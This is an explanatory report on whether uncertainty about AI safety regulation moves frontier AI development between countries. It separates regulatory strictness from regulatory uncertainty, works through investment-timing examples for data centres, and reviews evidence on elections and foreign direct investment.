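# Does uncertainty about safety regulation move frontier AI development between jurisdictions?

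## What is regulatory uncertainty, and how does it differ from strict regulation?

Regulatory uncertainty is a firm's inability to tell which rules will govern its business, or how officials and courts will apply them. Economists have written about policy uncertainty since at least the 1980s as a reason for firms to delay hiring and building. Companies and governments now say that unsettled rules will drive artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories and data centres abroad, and some governments hope to attract them. In 2026 Austria reportedly urged the European Union (EU) to explore attracting Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. According to The Recursive's *You can't regulate your way to AI sovereignty*, the proposed attraction was legal predictability, although critics had long cited Europe's rules as a reason for AI companies to stay away. In *America’s AI backlash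 won’t help Britain*, Dacombe (2026) doubts the hope of some technology optimists that new American rules after the November midterm elections will give Britain an edge.

People often also claim that strict rules drive firms away. In October 2026, *Europe risks startup exodus* (Yasmin and Sophia, 2026) reported a warning from the regional head of Amazon's cloud business that regulatory hurdles, along with shortages of funding and skills, were leading European startups to consider relocating. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, objects to the cost of compliance and the size of the fines. Both complaints could be made even if everyone knew what the rules were. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, argue instead that uncertainty is "far more disruptive to innovation than regulation itself".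 Some complaints could be about strictness or uncertainty. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, relayed a Politico report that AI executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation now called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything his predecessor had proposed. They may have objected to how improvised the crackdown was, how severe it was, or both.

Strictness and uncertainty call for different remedies, sometimes opposite ones. If strictness drives firms out, a government that wants to keep them should relax its rules. If uncertainty does, the government should settle the rules, and a demanding rule that everyone expects to last may work better than a light one that the next government will probably replace. Marcus, Aragon-Correa and Pinkse (2011), in *Firms, Regulatory Uncertainty, and the Natural Environment*, summarise research on China's environmental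 rules which found that tougher enforcement did not keep firms out of the market, and that firms welcomed stringency so long as it removed uncertainty. Companies also have an interest in blurring the distinction, since it is easier to ask publicly for clarity than for cheaper rules. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, treats this general kind of strategic behaviour, by companies and by countries, as a neglected part of the subject.

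### Expected cost and spread

Regulatory stringency is how costly or restrictive a firm expects the rules to be. Regulatory uncertainty is how far the rules or their enforcement could differ from that expectation.

Suppose a developer is comparing two countries. Country A has a settled rule that will cost the company $100 million a year in testing, reporting and lost time. Country B has no rule yet, and its parliament is as likely to pass one costing $200 million a year as to pass nothing. The expected cost in B is ½ × 0 + ½ × 200, or $100 million, the same as in A. The standard deviation, a common measure of spread, is zero in A and $100 million in B. The countries are equally strict in expected cost, so a developer that prefers A must be reacting to the uncertainty in B. One reason to care about uncertainty is the value of waiting before spending money that cannot be recovered. If B's parliament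 passed a $150 million rule, the country would become both stricter and more predictable.

The arithmetic works only if somebody can put odds on the outcomes. Marcus and colleagues distinguish four conditions: certainty, where managers can make a single best forecast; risk, where they can assign numerical odds; ambiguity, where they can describe the outcomes but not their odds; and unknowns, where they cannot even describe the outcomes. Much of AI policy is probably a case of ambiguity. A company can describe a ban on some class of model, but it has no record of similar bans from which to estimate a probability, and it can only guess the cost of being forbidden to sell a future product. "Spread" is then a looser notion than a standard deviation, but it is still distinct from expected cost.

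### Four sources of uncertainty

Regulatory uncertainty can concern whether a rule will be adopted, what it will say, how officials will enforce it, or whether a later government or court will reverse it. It does not end when a bill becomes law. *Hedging* (Marcus and Malen, 2021) describes regulation as a loop in which legislatures pass laws, administrators carry them out, courts reinterpret them, and a change of ruling party can bring wholesale revision.

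A current case of the first kind concerns where companies may build. *'We're going to keep it all in this country'* (Hale, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Trump was looking to ban American firms from building AI data centres in foreign countries. A company partway through planning an overseas site cannot know whether the site will be lawful, and this uncertainty favours building in the United States.

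Everyone can agree that a rule is coming years before its content is settled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI bills by a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding American state bills failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law. A company that had budgeted for the early drafts would have overestimated the cost. A rule's content can also remain unsettled after it passes. Marcus and Malen cite California, where legislators tried to ban assault weapons in 1989, and again in 1999 and 2006 because gun makers kept selling slightly altered versions.

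The EU and the United Kingdom have broadly similar data-protection laws, but enforcement can still differ. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States. GovAI attributes the gap to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of how the law applies to these models. Aggressive enforcement makes regulation stricter, while slow clarification makes it more uncertain, so even this unusually close comparison doesn't separate the effects of strictness and uncertainty.

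Governments can also reverse their policies. Marcus and colleagues recall that the Fukushima nuclear disaster led Germany and Japan to do so on energy. A reversal can loosen rules as well as tighten them. In the autumn of 2025, Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen think the order may disrupt innovation, because companies in those states can no longer be sure that the laws will stand.

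### What can move, and in what sense

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Compute is the chips and data centres used to train new models or to serve users, which means running finished models to answer their requests.

A country can gain or lose a developer's headquarters, its researchers, its training compute, the compute that serves users, or its product launches. There is little reason to expect these to respond to the same rule in the same way. A company can change where it is legally based without moving its staff. Training can take place far from any customer, whereas a service that must answer quickly benefits from being near its users. Some of these are also easier for governments to keep than others. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the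 US government could block a departing company from taking its money, its hardware or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Relocation means moving an existing headquarters, team or facility to another jurisdiction, as when a company closes its Paris laboratory and reopens it in London. Diversion means placing new investment elsewhere while existing operations stay, as when a company keeps its Paris laboratory but builds its next data centre in Texas instead of France. A company that builds nothing for two years while it waits for a rule has only delayed. Relocations are easy to observe, but identifying diversion requires a guess about where the company would otherwise have built. A delay can look exactly like diversion in any one year's figures.

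Relocating is only one possible response to regulatory uncertainty, and perhaps not the usual one. Marcus and colleagues list five ways for managers to cope with it: bet on the most likely outcome, choose a plan that works under any rule, wait, commit to a plan but keep a fallback, or lobby to shape the result. Leaving the country is not on the list, although Marcus and Malen mention that firms can shift operations between jurisdictions.

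Launch delays like those GovAI counted can keep a product from customers without moving any laboratories or chips. For example, EU users waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while it ranked as the most capable model, but developers in the EU could build on it from the same day as those in the United States.

### Safety rules and other rules

In this report, a safety rule is one that aims to prevent severe harm from an AI model, such as a requirement to test before release whether the model could help someone make weapons. AI companies also face rules on copyright, privacy, competition, energy, planning and public procurement, and many claims that "AI regulation" drives business away are about these other rules.

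Some of the regulation that affects AI development isn't about safety, as GovAI's figures illustrate most clearly. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and data protection appears to be the chief barrier, especially where companies train on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had held anything back, but this is limited reassurance because the Act's provisions on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025 and became enforceable in August 2026, after the data end. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) reports that Microsoft delayed an AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure how to comply with the Digital Markets Act. That is a case of regulatory uncertainty, but it concerns a competition law rather than a safety law. Rules for data centres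 can also be unrelated to whether the models inside are dangerous. Dacombe describes the platform of Amy Acton, who won the Ohio governor's race in 2026 and has proposed that data centres cover all their own costs, use union labour and build only on previously developed land. Such terms might well send a data centre to another state.

### Measuring uncertainty

Researchers cannot observe uncertainty directly, so they use proxies. The economist Nicholas Bloom, in Aventine's *Newsletter / Issue No. 83*, sorts these into market volatility, surveys and text. Surveys come closest to the definition above. Researchers ask a firm for low, middle and high forecasts of its sales, with a probability for each, and use the spread of the forecasts to measure its uncertainty. But sales vary for many reasons besides policy, and the standard way to measure policy uncertainty is to analyze text.

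Baker, Bloom and Davis (2016), in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, searched ten large American newspapers for articles containing a word from each of three groups: "economic" or "economy"; "uncertain" or "uncertainty"; and a policy term such as "Congress", "legislation" or "regulation". They divided each paper's monthly count by its total number of articles that month, put the papers on a common scale, averaged them and set the mean for 1985 to 2009 at 100. To check the results, trained students read about 12,000 articles, and a quarterly index built from their judgements had a correlation of 0.86 with the computer-generated one. *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026) describes this index as the most widely used measure.

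The index is broad. Baker and colleagues wanted it to capture doubt about who will decide policy, what they will do and when, and what the economic effects will be. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* (2020), a study of the index's assumptions, points out that the student readers were to accept an article even if it covered the matter "only to a limited extent". A narrower series for regulation rose from 11 in the mid-2000s to 29 during the financial crisis, on a scale where 100 is average policy uncertainty from 1985 to 2014. None of the eleven policy categories covers AI.

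In *Firm-Level Political Risk*, Hassan, Hollander and colleagues (2019) used transcripts of listed firms' earnings calls with analysts instead of newspapers. They counted how often political phrases occurred near words for risk or uncertainty in 178,173 transcripts. About 92% of the variation in this measure was between individual firms or within them over time, while economy-wide swings accounted for less than 1%. A national index may therefore be a very poor guide to the position of one AI developer.

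Other researchers use election dates, which are usually fixed regardless of the state of the economy. Baker and colleagues cite Julio and Yook (2012), who found that investment falls around national elections. But an election can change which policy people expect as well as how uncertain they are about it. According to Dacombe, after the 2026 midterms American markets priced in a slower build-out of compute and new controls on frontier models. The vote had settled who would hold office, but it had also raised the expected cost of the rules.

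The main difficulty with all the measures is that news of a possible rule usually raises both the expected cost and the spread of possible costs. If the $200 million bill has probability p of passing, the expected cost is 200p and the standard deviation is 200√(p(1 − p)), both in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the bill passes | Expected cost ($ million) | Standard deviation ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
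| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 20 | 60 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 180 | 60 |
| 100% | 200 | 0 |

Until the odds of passage reach 50%, the expected cost and the spread of possible costs rise together, so either could explain a fall in investment. Above 50%, the expected cost keeps rising while the spread shrinks. If investment recovers once the bill passes, the spread probably caused the fall, but if investment keeps falling, the cost probably did. Real laws seldom allow such a clean test, because even after a law passes, it is uncertain how it will be enforced and whether it will be reversed.

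The effect of uncertainty is also hard to separate from the state of the economy. Baker and colleagues found that a rise in their index as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 foreshadows a fall of about 6% in American investment, but they do not claim to have proved causation, because governments change policy in response to bad times. *Really Uncertain Business Cycles* (Bloom, Floetotto and colleagues, 2018) concludes that recessions are best modelled as worse prospects combined with greater uncertainty. Stringency is also hard to measure, so researchers cannot easily subtract its effect. The Kenan Institute's *Up to Code* notes that requirements differ by industry and that many firms answer to several jurisdictions at once.

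Hassan and colleagues tried to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of expected cost by also counting political phrases that occurred near positive or negative words, to gauge whether the news was good or bad. Firms facing more political risk still cut investment and hiring when this measure of tone was held constant. This is good evidence that uncertainty matters in its own right, though tone is a rough proxy for expected cost, and political risk includes budgets and government contracts as well as regulation.

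Sinclair and Xie (2022), in *Sentiment and Uncertainty about Regulation*, applied a similar separation to regulation alone, using 608,172 American newspaper articles, and found nearly the opposite. A turn towards negative coverage of regulation preceded large and lasting falls in output and employment. A rise in uncertainty about regulation had little or only a temporary effect, with energy a partial exception. The disagreement may come from the level of analysis, since expansion by rivals can offset cutbacks at exposed firms in national totals. The measures themselves are a less likely explanation, because GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing Regulatory Uncertainty with Other Policy Uncertainty Measures* (2022) describes them as closely related. Either way, Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen go further than this evidence allows when they rank uncertainty above regulation as a source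 of harm.

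## When should unsettled rules make a firm wait, leave or build at once?

An investment is irreversible if the firm cannot get its money back when conditions turn out badly. A data centre's site is an example, since the foundations and the power line are worth little to anyone who does not want a data centre there. The central result of the economic theory of such investments is that uncertainty makes firms postpone investing. The theory gives much weaker grounds for expecting them to go abroad, because a firm that only wants to know the rules can wait for them where it is.

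### The value of deciding later

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, argues that a firm that can delay an investment but not undo it should sometimes wait, even when the expected income, discounted to today's money, exceeds the cost. This contradicts the rule taught to business students, which is to invest whenever that income at least equals the cost. His example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will go to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected gain of $300. A firm that waits a year and builds only if the price has risen gives up the first year's income, but it avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth $550 if the price fell. Its expected gain is $386 in today's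 money. The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost income would outweigh the benefit of waiting, and the firm should build at once.

In general, a firm should build now only if the project's net value today exceeds the discounted value of deciding later:

V − I > E[max(V′ − I, 0)] ÷ (1 + r)

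Here V is the project's expected worth if the firm builds today, I is its cost, V′ is its worth once the news has arrived, and r is the discount rate over the wait. The formula uses "max" because a firm that has waited can decline to build, so its worst result is zero. *Investment under Uncertainty*, by Dixit and Pindyck, was the first book to describe this approach in detail.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) argues that a firm should commit to an investment only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that it will regret the investment, multiplied by the size of the mistake. Only possible bad news is therefore a reason to wait, because if the news is good, however good, the firm will be glad to have built already. Even an investor who enjoyed gambling would wait. Bernanke also points out that uncertainty which is unlikely to shrink soon has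 no effect on the decision, because the firm gains nothing by waiting. A bill due for a vote in the spring is therefore a better reason to hold off than a general sense that AI policy will be unstable for a decade.

Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, models a single tax change whose size the firm does not yet know, which is close to the situation of a pending law. The firm stops investing for a time before the change, saves up projects and cash, and then invests in a burst. The burst is bigger if the new tax is lower. If the change is a long way off, the pause begins only as the change gets nearer. If the date is uncertain too, the firm still pauses, so long as the change is likely enough to come soon. On this account, investment in a country with an unsettled rule dips and then at least partly rebounds, so counting projects during the dip would overestimate the country's loss.

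### One data centre, two countries

None of these models has a second country with settled rules, but one is easy to add. Suppose a data centre costs 100. In country A, it will be worth 160 if the government adopts light rules and 80 if it adopts strict ones, with equal odds. The government will decide in a year. In country B, the rules are settled and the data centre is certain to be worth 112. The discount rate is 10%. The firm wants one data centre and is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average result.

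Building now yields 20 on average in A (the average of 160 and 80, less 100) and 12 in B. A firm that waits will build in A if the rules are light, for a gain of 60, and in B if they are strict, for a gain of 12. Waiting is therefore worth (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 12) ÷ 1.1, or 32.7, so the firm waits. Bernanke's rule gives the same answer. Delay costs 1.8, the interest lost on an expected gain of 20. If the rules turn out to be strict, a firm that has already built in A loses 20 when it could have made 12 in B, a difference of 32. Multiplied by the 0.5 chance of strict rules and discounted for a year, that difference is worth 14.5, far more than the cost of delay.

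The firm would build in A immediately if A had already settled on a rule that made the data centre worth 120, its average value in the uncertain case. Building at once would still yield 20, but waiting would yield only 20 ÷ 1.1, or 18.2. Expected stringency is the same in both cases, so uncertainty accounts for the whole delay.

Now suppose the rules are unsettled again, but rivals are racing to build, which cuts the value of waiting a year by 70%, to 9.8. The firm builds in A at once, although it knows no more about the rules than before. If its lenders refuse to fund any project that could lose money, however, it cannot build in A, so it builds in B for a gain of 12.

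| Conditions in A | Build in A now | Build in B now | Wait a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules unsettled | 20 | 12 | 32.7 | Wait |
| Rules settled, surely worth 120 | 20 | 12 | 18.2 | Build in A |
| Rules unsettled, with a race | 20 | 12 | 9.8 | Build in A |
| Rules unsettled, with a race and cautious lenders | No funding | 12 | 9.8 | Build in B |

Only the firm with cautious lenders goes abroad because of uncertainty. A risk-neutral firm that cannot wait compares an expected gain of 20 in A with 12 abroad, and the spread of outcomes in A does not affect either number. If the possible values in A were 180 and 60 instead of 160 and 80, the average would still be 120 and the firm would still build there. It would leave if the odds of strict rules rose to 70%, because the expected gain in A would drop to 4. Its managers might well say publicly that they had left because of regulatory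 uncertainty, even though the standard deviation would have fallen from 40 to 36.7.

The firm that waits also ends up in B half the time, because A has by then settled on strict rules. The option of moving to B makes the firm more willing to wait for A's decision, since it raises the value of waiting from 27.3 to 32.7.

If a large developer wants more than one data centre, uncertainty can affect the order in which it builds them. Suppose each country has one suitable site. Building on both now yields 32. Building in B now and deciding about A in a year yields 12 plus 27.3, or 39.3, so even a risk-neutral firm starts with B. That year's figures would look like diversion, but the firm will still build in A if the rules turn out to be light.

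### Who cannot bear the bad outcome?

Lenders would not necessarily refuse to finance a data centre in A. Suppose a lender puts up the whole 100 and wants only to break even on average, leaving interest aside. It can ask for 120 if the rules are light and take the data centre, worth 80, if they are strict, which averages 100. The firm keeps 40 under light rules and nothing under strict ones, so its expected gain is still 20. Uncertainty would stop lenders from financing the data centre only if they disliked risk, faced limits on the losses they could run, or could not put odds on the outcomes, as may well be the case with AI rules.

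Insurance could solve the lenders' problem. A contract that paid the firm 40 under strict rules and cost it 40 under light ones would make the data centre worth 120 either way. But a firm that could wait would still do so, because waiting can prevent a bad investment, while insurance only spreads the cost of one. In Pindyck's widget factory example, the owner could use the futures market to cancel out the price risk, but building now would still yield $300 and waiting $386.

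The companies that uncertainty could drive abroad are mainly those that depend on cautious lenders or could not survive a large loss, such as a start-up borrowing against a single site. A company that pays for its data centres out of profits, or with money from shareholders who have many other investments, has less reason to leave. This weakens the claim that unsettled rules will push out the largest frontier developers in particular, although even a rich company may avoid a bet that could ruin it.

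Rodrik (1989), in *Policy Uncertainty and Private Investment in Developing Countries*, seems at first to reach a different conclusion with risk-neutral investors. The paper, published in a journal in 1991, considers a government that has just made a reform investors like but suspect will not last. They can bring their money home or leave it abroad at a safe return, and they pay a cost to move it in either direction. They bring it home only if the return there covers the cost of moving in and also exceeds the return abroad by a premium, which equals the yearly chance that the reform collapses times the combined cost of moving in and out. If that combined cost is three quarters of the capital, a 10% chance of collapse requires a subsidy of 7.5 percentage points to offset it, and a 20% chance requires 15 points. A reform that raised returns by 10 points would discourage investment on balance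 if investors put the chance of collapse above 13.3%.

The tax that Rodrik says policy uncertainty imposes on investment is an expected cost, the probability of collapse multiplied by the resulting loss. The reform in his model can collapse but cannot improve, so a higher chance of collapse makes the average outcome worse as well as less certain. A risk-neutral investor reacts to the average, so the tax is real but is an effect of stringency rather than uncertainty.

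Brusco and Glass show that uncertainty about a tax can also lower the expected after-tax return, even for a risk-neutral firm, if the tax tends to be high when the firm is productive. They estimate that in practice taxes tend to be lower when firms are productive, which encourages investment about as much as a 1% subsidy. AI safety rules are probably closer to the kind of tax that lowers returns, because governments aim them at the most capable models. Suppose a model is equally likely to be worth 300 or 100, and a rule that takes 20% of its value has a 50% chance of applying. The rule's expected cost is 20 if it applies at random, but 30 if it applies only when the model is worth 300. A developer that assumed the first when the second was true would underestimate the cost by a third.

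### Races

A firm can wait only if the opportunity will still be there. The delay in Stokey's model depends on each project belonging to one investor. If several investors could take up the same project, they would compete to be first and nobody would delay. Pindyck gives the example of a market with room for only one firm, where the expected arrival of a competitor removes the option to wait. The simplest way to add rivals to such a model is to take their arrival as given, without explaining why they enter. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey, describes two versions of this. A rival whose arrival the firm can foresee acts like a steady charge for waiting, while one that may turn up at any time acts like the risk of a sudden loss of profit. Both bring investment forward. The survey describes game theory as more suitable because it can explain why rivals decide to enter.

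Those decisions matter for AI because many of a developer's rivals may be waiting for the same government. In the two-country example, waiting loses 70% of its value only if the others build. If they all wait, waiting is worth 32.7 to each of them, and no firm has a reason to build unless being first would earn it more than that. If they all build, waiting is worth 9.8, and each is right to build. Both outcomes are stable, so unsettled rules could delay the whole industry or no one, depending on what each firm expects the others to do. A rival in another country, which is not waiting for A's decision, makes a general pause harder to sustain. Competition can even prolong a delay. If one company can learn by watching another go through the first approval or the first lawsuit, each would prefer the other to go first.

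In the example, the firm stops waiting if delay would remove more than about 39% of the opportunity's value. With only ordinary discounting at 10% a year, it would wait up to six years for A to settle its rules. If the opportunity also lost 30% of its value each year, the firm would wait one year but not two.

Frontier developers are racing to train and sell the most capable models, and a model that arrives a year late may earn a fraction of what it would have earned on time. A plot of land with permits and a promised power connection, however, belongs to whoever holds it and will probably still be valuable next year. The race therefore weakens the case for postponing a training run much more than the case for postponing construction on a particular site. A developer in a hurry may rent existing capacity while it waits to build its own.

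### Reasons to start early

Waiting is less attractive if construction takes a long time and the firm can stop partway. Ignoring country B, suppose that preparing the site in A takes a year and costs 5, after which the firm can spend the other 95 or abandon the project. If the firm starts preparing now, it will know the rules before it has to spend the 95, and its expected gain is 24.5. If it waits for the rules before doing anything, the project opens a year later under light rules, and the expected gain is almost the same, at 24.6. Now suppose the possible values spread to 200 and 40, with the same average. Starting early then yields 42.7 and waiting yields 41.1. The added uncertainty favours starting early because the firm loses only the 5 if the rules are strict, whereas waiting would delay a larger gain by a year if they are light.

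Bar-Ilan and Strange showed in 1996 that uncertainty could hasten investment when construction takes long enough. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, simplified their model to solve it exactly. Uncertainty always reduces investment if the lag between investing and earning is short. With a long enough lag, moderate uncertainty increases investment and only greater uncertainty reduces it. The range over which uncertainty increases investment widens as the lag grows. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* gives a limiting case in which the lag is sufficiently long and the discount rate is zero. A firm facing uncertainty should then build at the same time and on the same scale as one that knows the future. Because grid connections take a long time, data centres would be towards the long-lag end, at least for cheap early steps such as buying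 land and applying for power. Announcements of new sites may therefore be poor evidence that developers have stopped worrying about rules, because many announced sites can still be abandoned at little cost.

Firms also have reason to hurry if they have an advantage they may lose. Hassett and Metcalf (1994), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, observe that prices move constantly, whereas a tax rate tends to stay fixed for years and then jump. They find that uncertainty about prices slows investment, while uncertainty about such jumps speeds it up. A firm that has favourable tax treatment today but may lose it next year does best to invest now. Regulation also tends to change in jumps, and conditions are often favourable in a country that has no AI rule yet.

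Unsettled rules can make a firm build at once only if it can lock in the current terms. Suppose country A promises to exempt any data centre begun before the new rules. Building now then yields a certain 60, against 32.7 for waiting, so the firm builds at once, and even the cautious lenders agree. An exemption with about a one-in-three chance of holding is enough to make building now the better choice. Without any exemption, the same pending rule produced a year's delay, so two countries debating otherwise identical laws could see opposite effects on construction because of a single clause about existing projects. Some of the data centres built in the resulting rush would have been built the following year anyway.

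An exemption is worth more for a data centre than for a model, because a data centre that escapes a rule on energy or planning keeps the advantage for decades. Frontier developers replace their models so often that an exemption for those already trained would lose most of its value within a year or two. They would therefore gain little by rushing to finish training before a safety rule took effect. Companies may also go ahead under uncertainty for reasons unrelated to deadlines, as some power firms did when climate rules were unsettled.

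### Leaving before anything has happened

The strongest claim about relocation is that fear of a rule will drive companies out before any government adopts it. A model of natural disasters offers some support. Kato and Okubo (2022), in *The Resilience of FDI to Natural Disasters through Industrial Linkages*, consider foreign firms that buy from local suppliers in a host country. (FDI is foreign direct investment, which gives a company control of a business or facility in another country.) A disaster will raise the suppliers' costs, but the foreign firms would still earn more by staying than by leaving. They stay for good if they know when the disaster will strike, but if they know only how often disasters occur on average, they may leave before the first one. The more frequent they think disasters are, the sooner they leave.

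The result depends on Kato and Okubo's strong assumption that, when the date is unknown, firms expect enormous disasters after the first one. Firms that know the date don't expect this. The comparison therefore changes both the uncertainty about timing and the expected damage, and the second change may explain the early departures. The formula for a firm's lifetime earnings also leaves out the cost of moving. And the condition for leaving immediately is easier to meet when the first shock is milder, which is hard to accept as a description of how managers behave.

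Still, in the model, early exit would make sense if a small first step convinced companies that much stricter rules were coming. A modest reporting requirement could have that effect if developers expected it to lead eventually to a ban, and if they could escape the ban by moving cheaply. Moving would be much cheaper for a developer with a few dozen researchers and rented computers in a country than for one that has just built a power station there.

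### Why moves outlast their cause

Once a firm has moved, settling the rules may not bring it back. Economists call this hysteresis, the persistence of an effect after its cause has gone. Pindyck gives the example of foreign companies that entered the American market when the dollar was strong and went on selling there after it had weakened. The effect persists because the firm has already paid the costs of setting up. If A adopts light rules a year after the firm in the earlier example was sent to B by its lenders, a data centre in A is worth 160, compared with 112 in B. But to move, the firm would have to give up its site in B and spend another 100. Unless it could recover more than 52 by selling what it had built in B, it should stay there. It would build its next data centre in A. A country can thus lose the facilities that firms would have built there during a period of uncertainty and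 still attract later ones.

The same costs also keep firms in a country that turns strict. A firm that built in A and then got the strict rules has a data centre worth 80. It would not build there again, but it will not leave unless it can get more than 80 by doing so. Rodrik finds this encouraging for reformers, because capital stays if a reform survives long enough to attract it and the later reversal is not too severe. It is less encouraging for AI developers, since a government may find it easier to impose a costly rule on them after they have built than before. Developers who foresee that will want some assurance in advance, and without it they will expect lower returns even while the current rules are light.

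The effects of firms leaving can last longer when firms depend on each other. In the basic version of Kato and Okubo's model, the departure of foreign firms shrinks the local industry that supplied them, and the foreign firms then do not return even if the host country recovers completely. However, firms that rely more on local suppliers are less likely to leave. AI research may be similar where developers draw on a shared pool of specialised staff. Developers would find it hard to leave a city with such a pool, but if enough of them did, the pool would be hard to rebuild.

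### Chips, buildings and power lines

Developers replace the chips in a data centre within a few years, because newer ones do much more work for the same electricity. This short life limits the harm that future rules can do. If a chip pays for itself in three years, a law that arrives in the fourth comes too late to cause a loss on it. Fast ageing also gives a firm that has not yet bought its chips a reason to wait, since it can get better ones for the same money later. Once it has bought them, each idle month uses up a good part of their working life. Uncertainty should therefore delay orders more than it delays the use of chips that have already arrived.

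Chips can also be moved or sold, so spending on them is less irreversible than spending on the building, though Pindyck notes that even new computers resell for well below what they cost. How much this mobility matters depends on how badly strict rules would hurt the firm. Suppose that chips account for 70 of the data centre's cost of 100, and that the firm can ship them to B as good as new and put up another building there for 30. Under strict rules it could stay in A with a data centre worth 80, or spend 30 to move and have one worth 112, which leaves 82, so being able to leave adds only 2.

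If A might ban the data centre's work altogether, being able to leave is worth a great deal. Suppose the chance of a ban is 50% and the firm is in too much of a hurry to wait. If it could not move its chips, building in A would lose 20 on average, so it would choose B, which yields 12. If it could move them, building in A would yield 21 on average, and it would choose A. A's advantage disappears once shipping, lost time and ageing cost more than 18, about a quarter of the price of the chips. It also disappears if A can stop the chips from leaving, as Redwood Research thinks the US government could. Mobile chips therefore make a developer more willing to build in a country with unsettled rules, and quicker to leave if the rules turn out very badly.

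Buildings, substations and power lines cannot be moved, and they take so long to pay for themselves that several governments may affect the return. If unsettled rules delay any part of frontier AI, it is probably this construction. But the rules that matter most to it are those on energy, land and the lawful use of the site over decades. A safety rule on testing models before release applies to a product that the developer could train in one country and sell in another, so it lowers a particular building's value only if the rule depends on where the computing takes place.

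## Does policy uncertainty move investment across borders?

In theory, unsettled rules should delay more investment than they send abroad. Economists have tested this mostly with official statistics on foreign direct investment (FDI), which count a company as a direct investor once it owns at least 10% of a foreign business. The totals combine new share capital, loans from the parent company and profits that the foreign business keeps. This research covers economic policy in general, so it can show how companies usually respond to uncertainty but not how an AI developer would respond to an unsettled safety rule.

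### Pauses before elections

Julio and Yook (2013), in *Policy Uncertainty, Irreversibility, and Cross-Border Flows of Capital*, tracked what American companies invested each quarter in their affiliates in 43 countries from 1994 to mid-2010. In the quarter before a national election in the host country, that investment was about 12% lower than usual. They had earlier found that companies' domestic investment fell by only 4.8% around elections. Because some governments call early elections when the economy is doing well, they repeated the test on countries whose laws fix the date, and investment still fell by 9.5%. The drop was largest for close races, and there was almost no drop when the winning margin was wide. The 2016 published version adds that investment rose again after the vote and varied much less around elections in countries with strong institutions.

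An election can bring the prospect of worse policy as well as uncertainty. To separate the two, Julio and Yook compared FDI with portfolio investment, meaning purchases of foreign shares and bonds, which investors can quickly sell. Worse prospects should reduce both, whereas uncertainty should mainly reduce investment that is hard to undo. Only FDI fell, which is good but not conclusive evidence that uncertainty was the cause. Worse prospects could also have this effect, because share prices can drop as soon as prospects worsen and investors may then keep buying at the lower price, whereas the cost of building a factory doesn't adjust in that way.

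The effect is small over a whole electoral cycle. The countries voted every 16.4 quarters on average, so a 12% fall in one quarter is less than 1% of the investment between elections, even if companies never make up the shortfall. It is harder to tell whether they do. If they had only postponed their projects, investment should rise above its normal level for a while after the vote, as in Stokey's model. American elections also depressed American investment abroad, but Julio and Yook describe only a return to normal levels after those elections.

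FDI is also a poor guide to how much companies build abroad. In *FDI, liquidity, and political uncertainty*, Jahn and Stricker (2022) cite an estimate that the foreign affiliates of American companies kept up to 43% of their assets in cash or other liquid forms in 2004. When Jahn and Stricker split the quarterly FDI of 76 countries into its components, they found that elections reduced only the profits that foreign businesses retained in the sample as a whole, and rich countries accounted for most of that effect. In poorer countries, elections reduced new share capital instead. Companies usually enter a country with new capital and expand there with retained profits, so elections in rich countries seem to delay expansion by companies already present more than they deter newcomers. Some of the fall in retained profits may not reflect any change in construction, since a company can lower them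 by sending a quarter's profits home without cancelling a project.

### When the vote settles little

Many regulatory disputes, unlike elections, have no set date. *Elections Matter*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Arakelyan and Evdokimova (2025), examines what happens when uncertainty outlasts the vote, using quarterly data on private capital flows into 38 emerging economies from 1990 to 2020. Declines in these flows lasted longest, through the two quarters after the election, when the incumbent had lost and the new government's policies were unclear, when there had been violence, or when the election took place outside the regular schedule. In these cases, the vote had not resolved investors' uncertainty, so they had reason to keep waiting.

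In the least politically stable 25% of countries, inflows fell 28% from the quarter before the election, while countries with above-average stability had no statistically significant fall. The effects are therefore probably smaller in the richer countries now competing for AI laboratories. The longer falls may also have other causes, because unscheduled elections in the sample often coincided with political crises. The figures include bank lending and portfolio investment as well as FDI, although FDI and cross-border lending appeared to fall more than portfolio investment.

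### Uncertainty in the host country

Elections happen only every few years, so Choi, Furceri and Yoon (2020), in *Policy Uncertainty and Foreign Direct Investment*, used the newspaper index of policy uncertainty instead. They studied annual investment into 16 host countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany, from 1985 to 2013. Their data separated investment by source country, so they could compare, for example, what Japanese companies invested in Germany and in Canada in the same year. Anything that made Japanese companies generally more reluctant to invest abroad would affect both figures and drop out of the comparison. A rise of one standard deviation in a host's uncertainty, or about 42% in the index, reduced investment by 16.5% of its average. They also found a fall when they used only the part of the uncertainty that fixed-date elections could explain.

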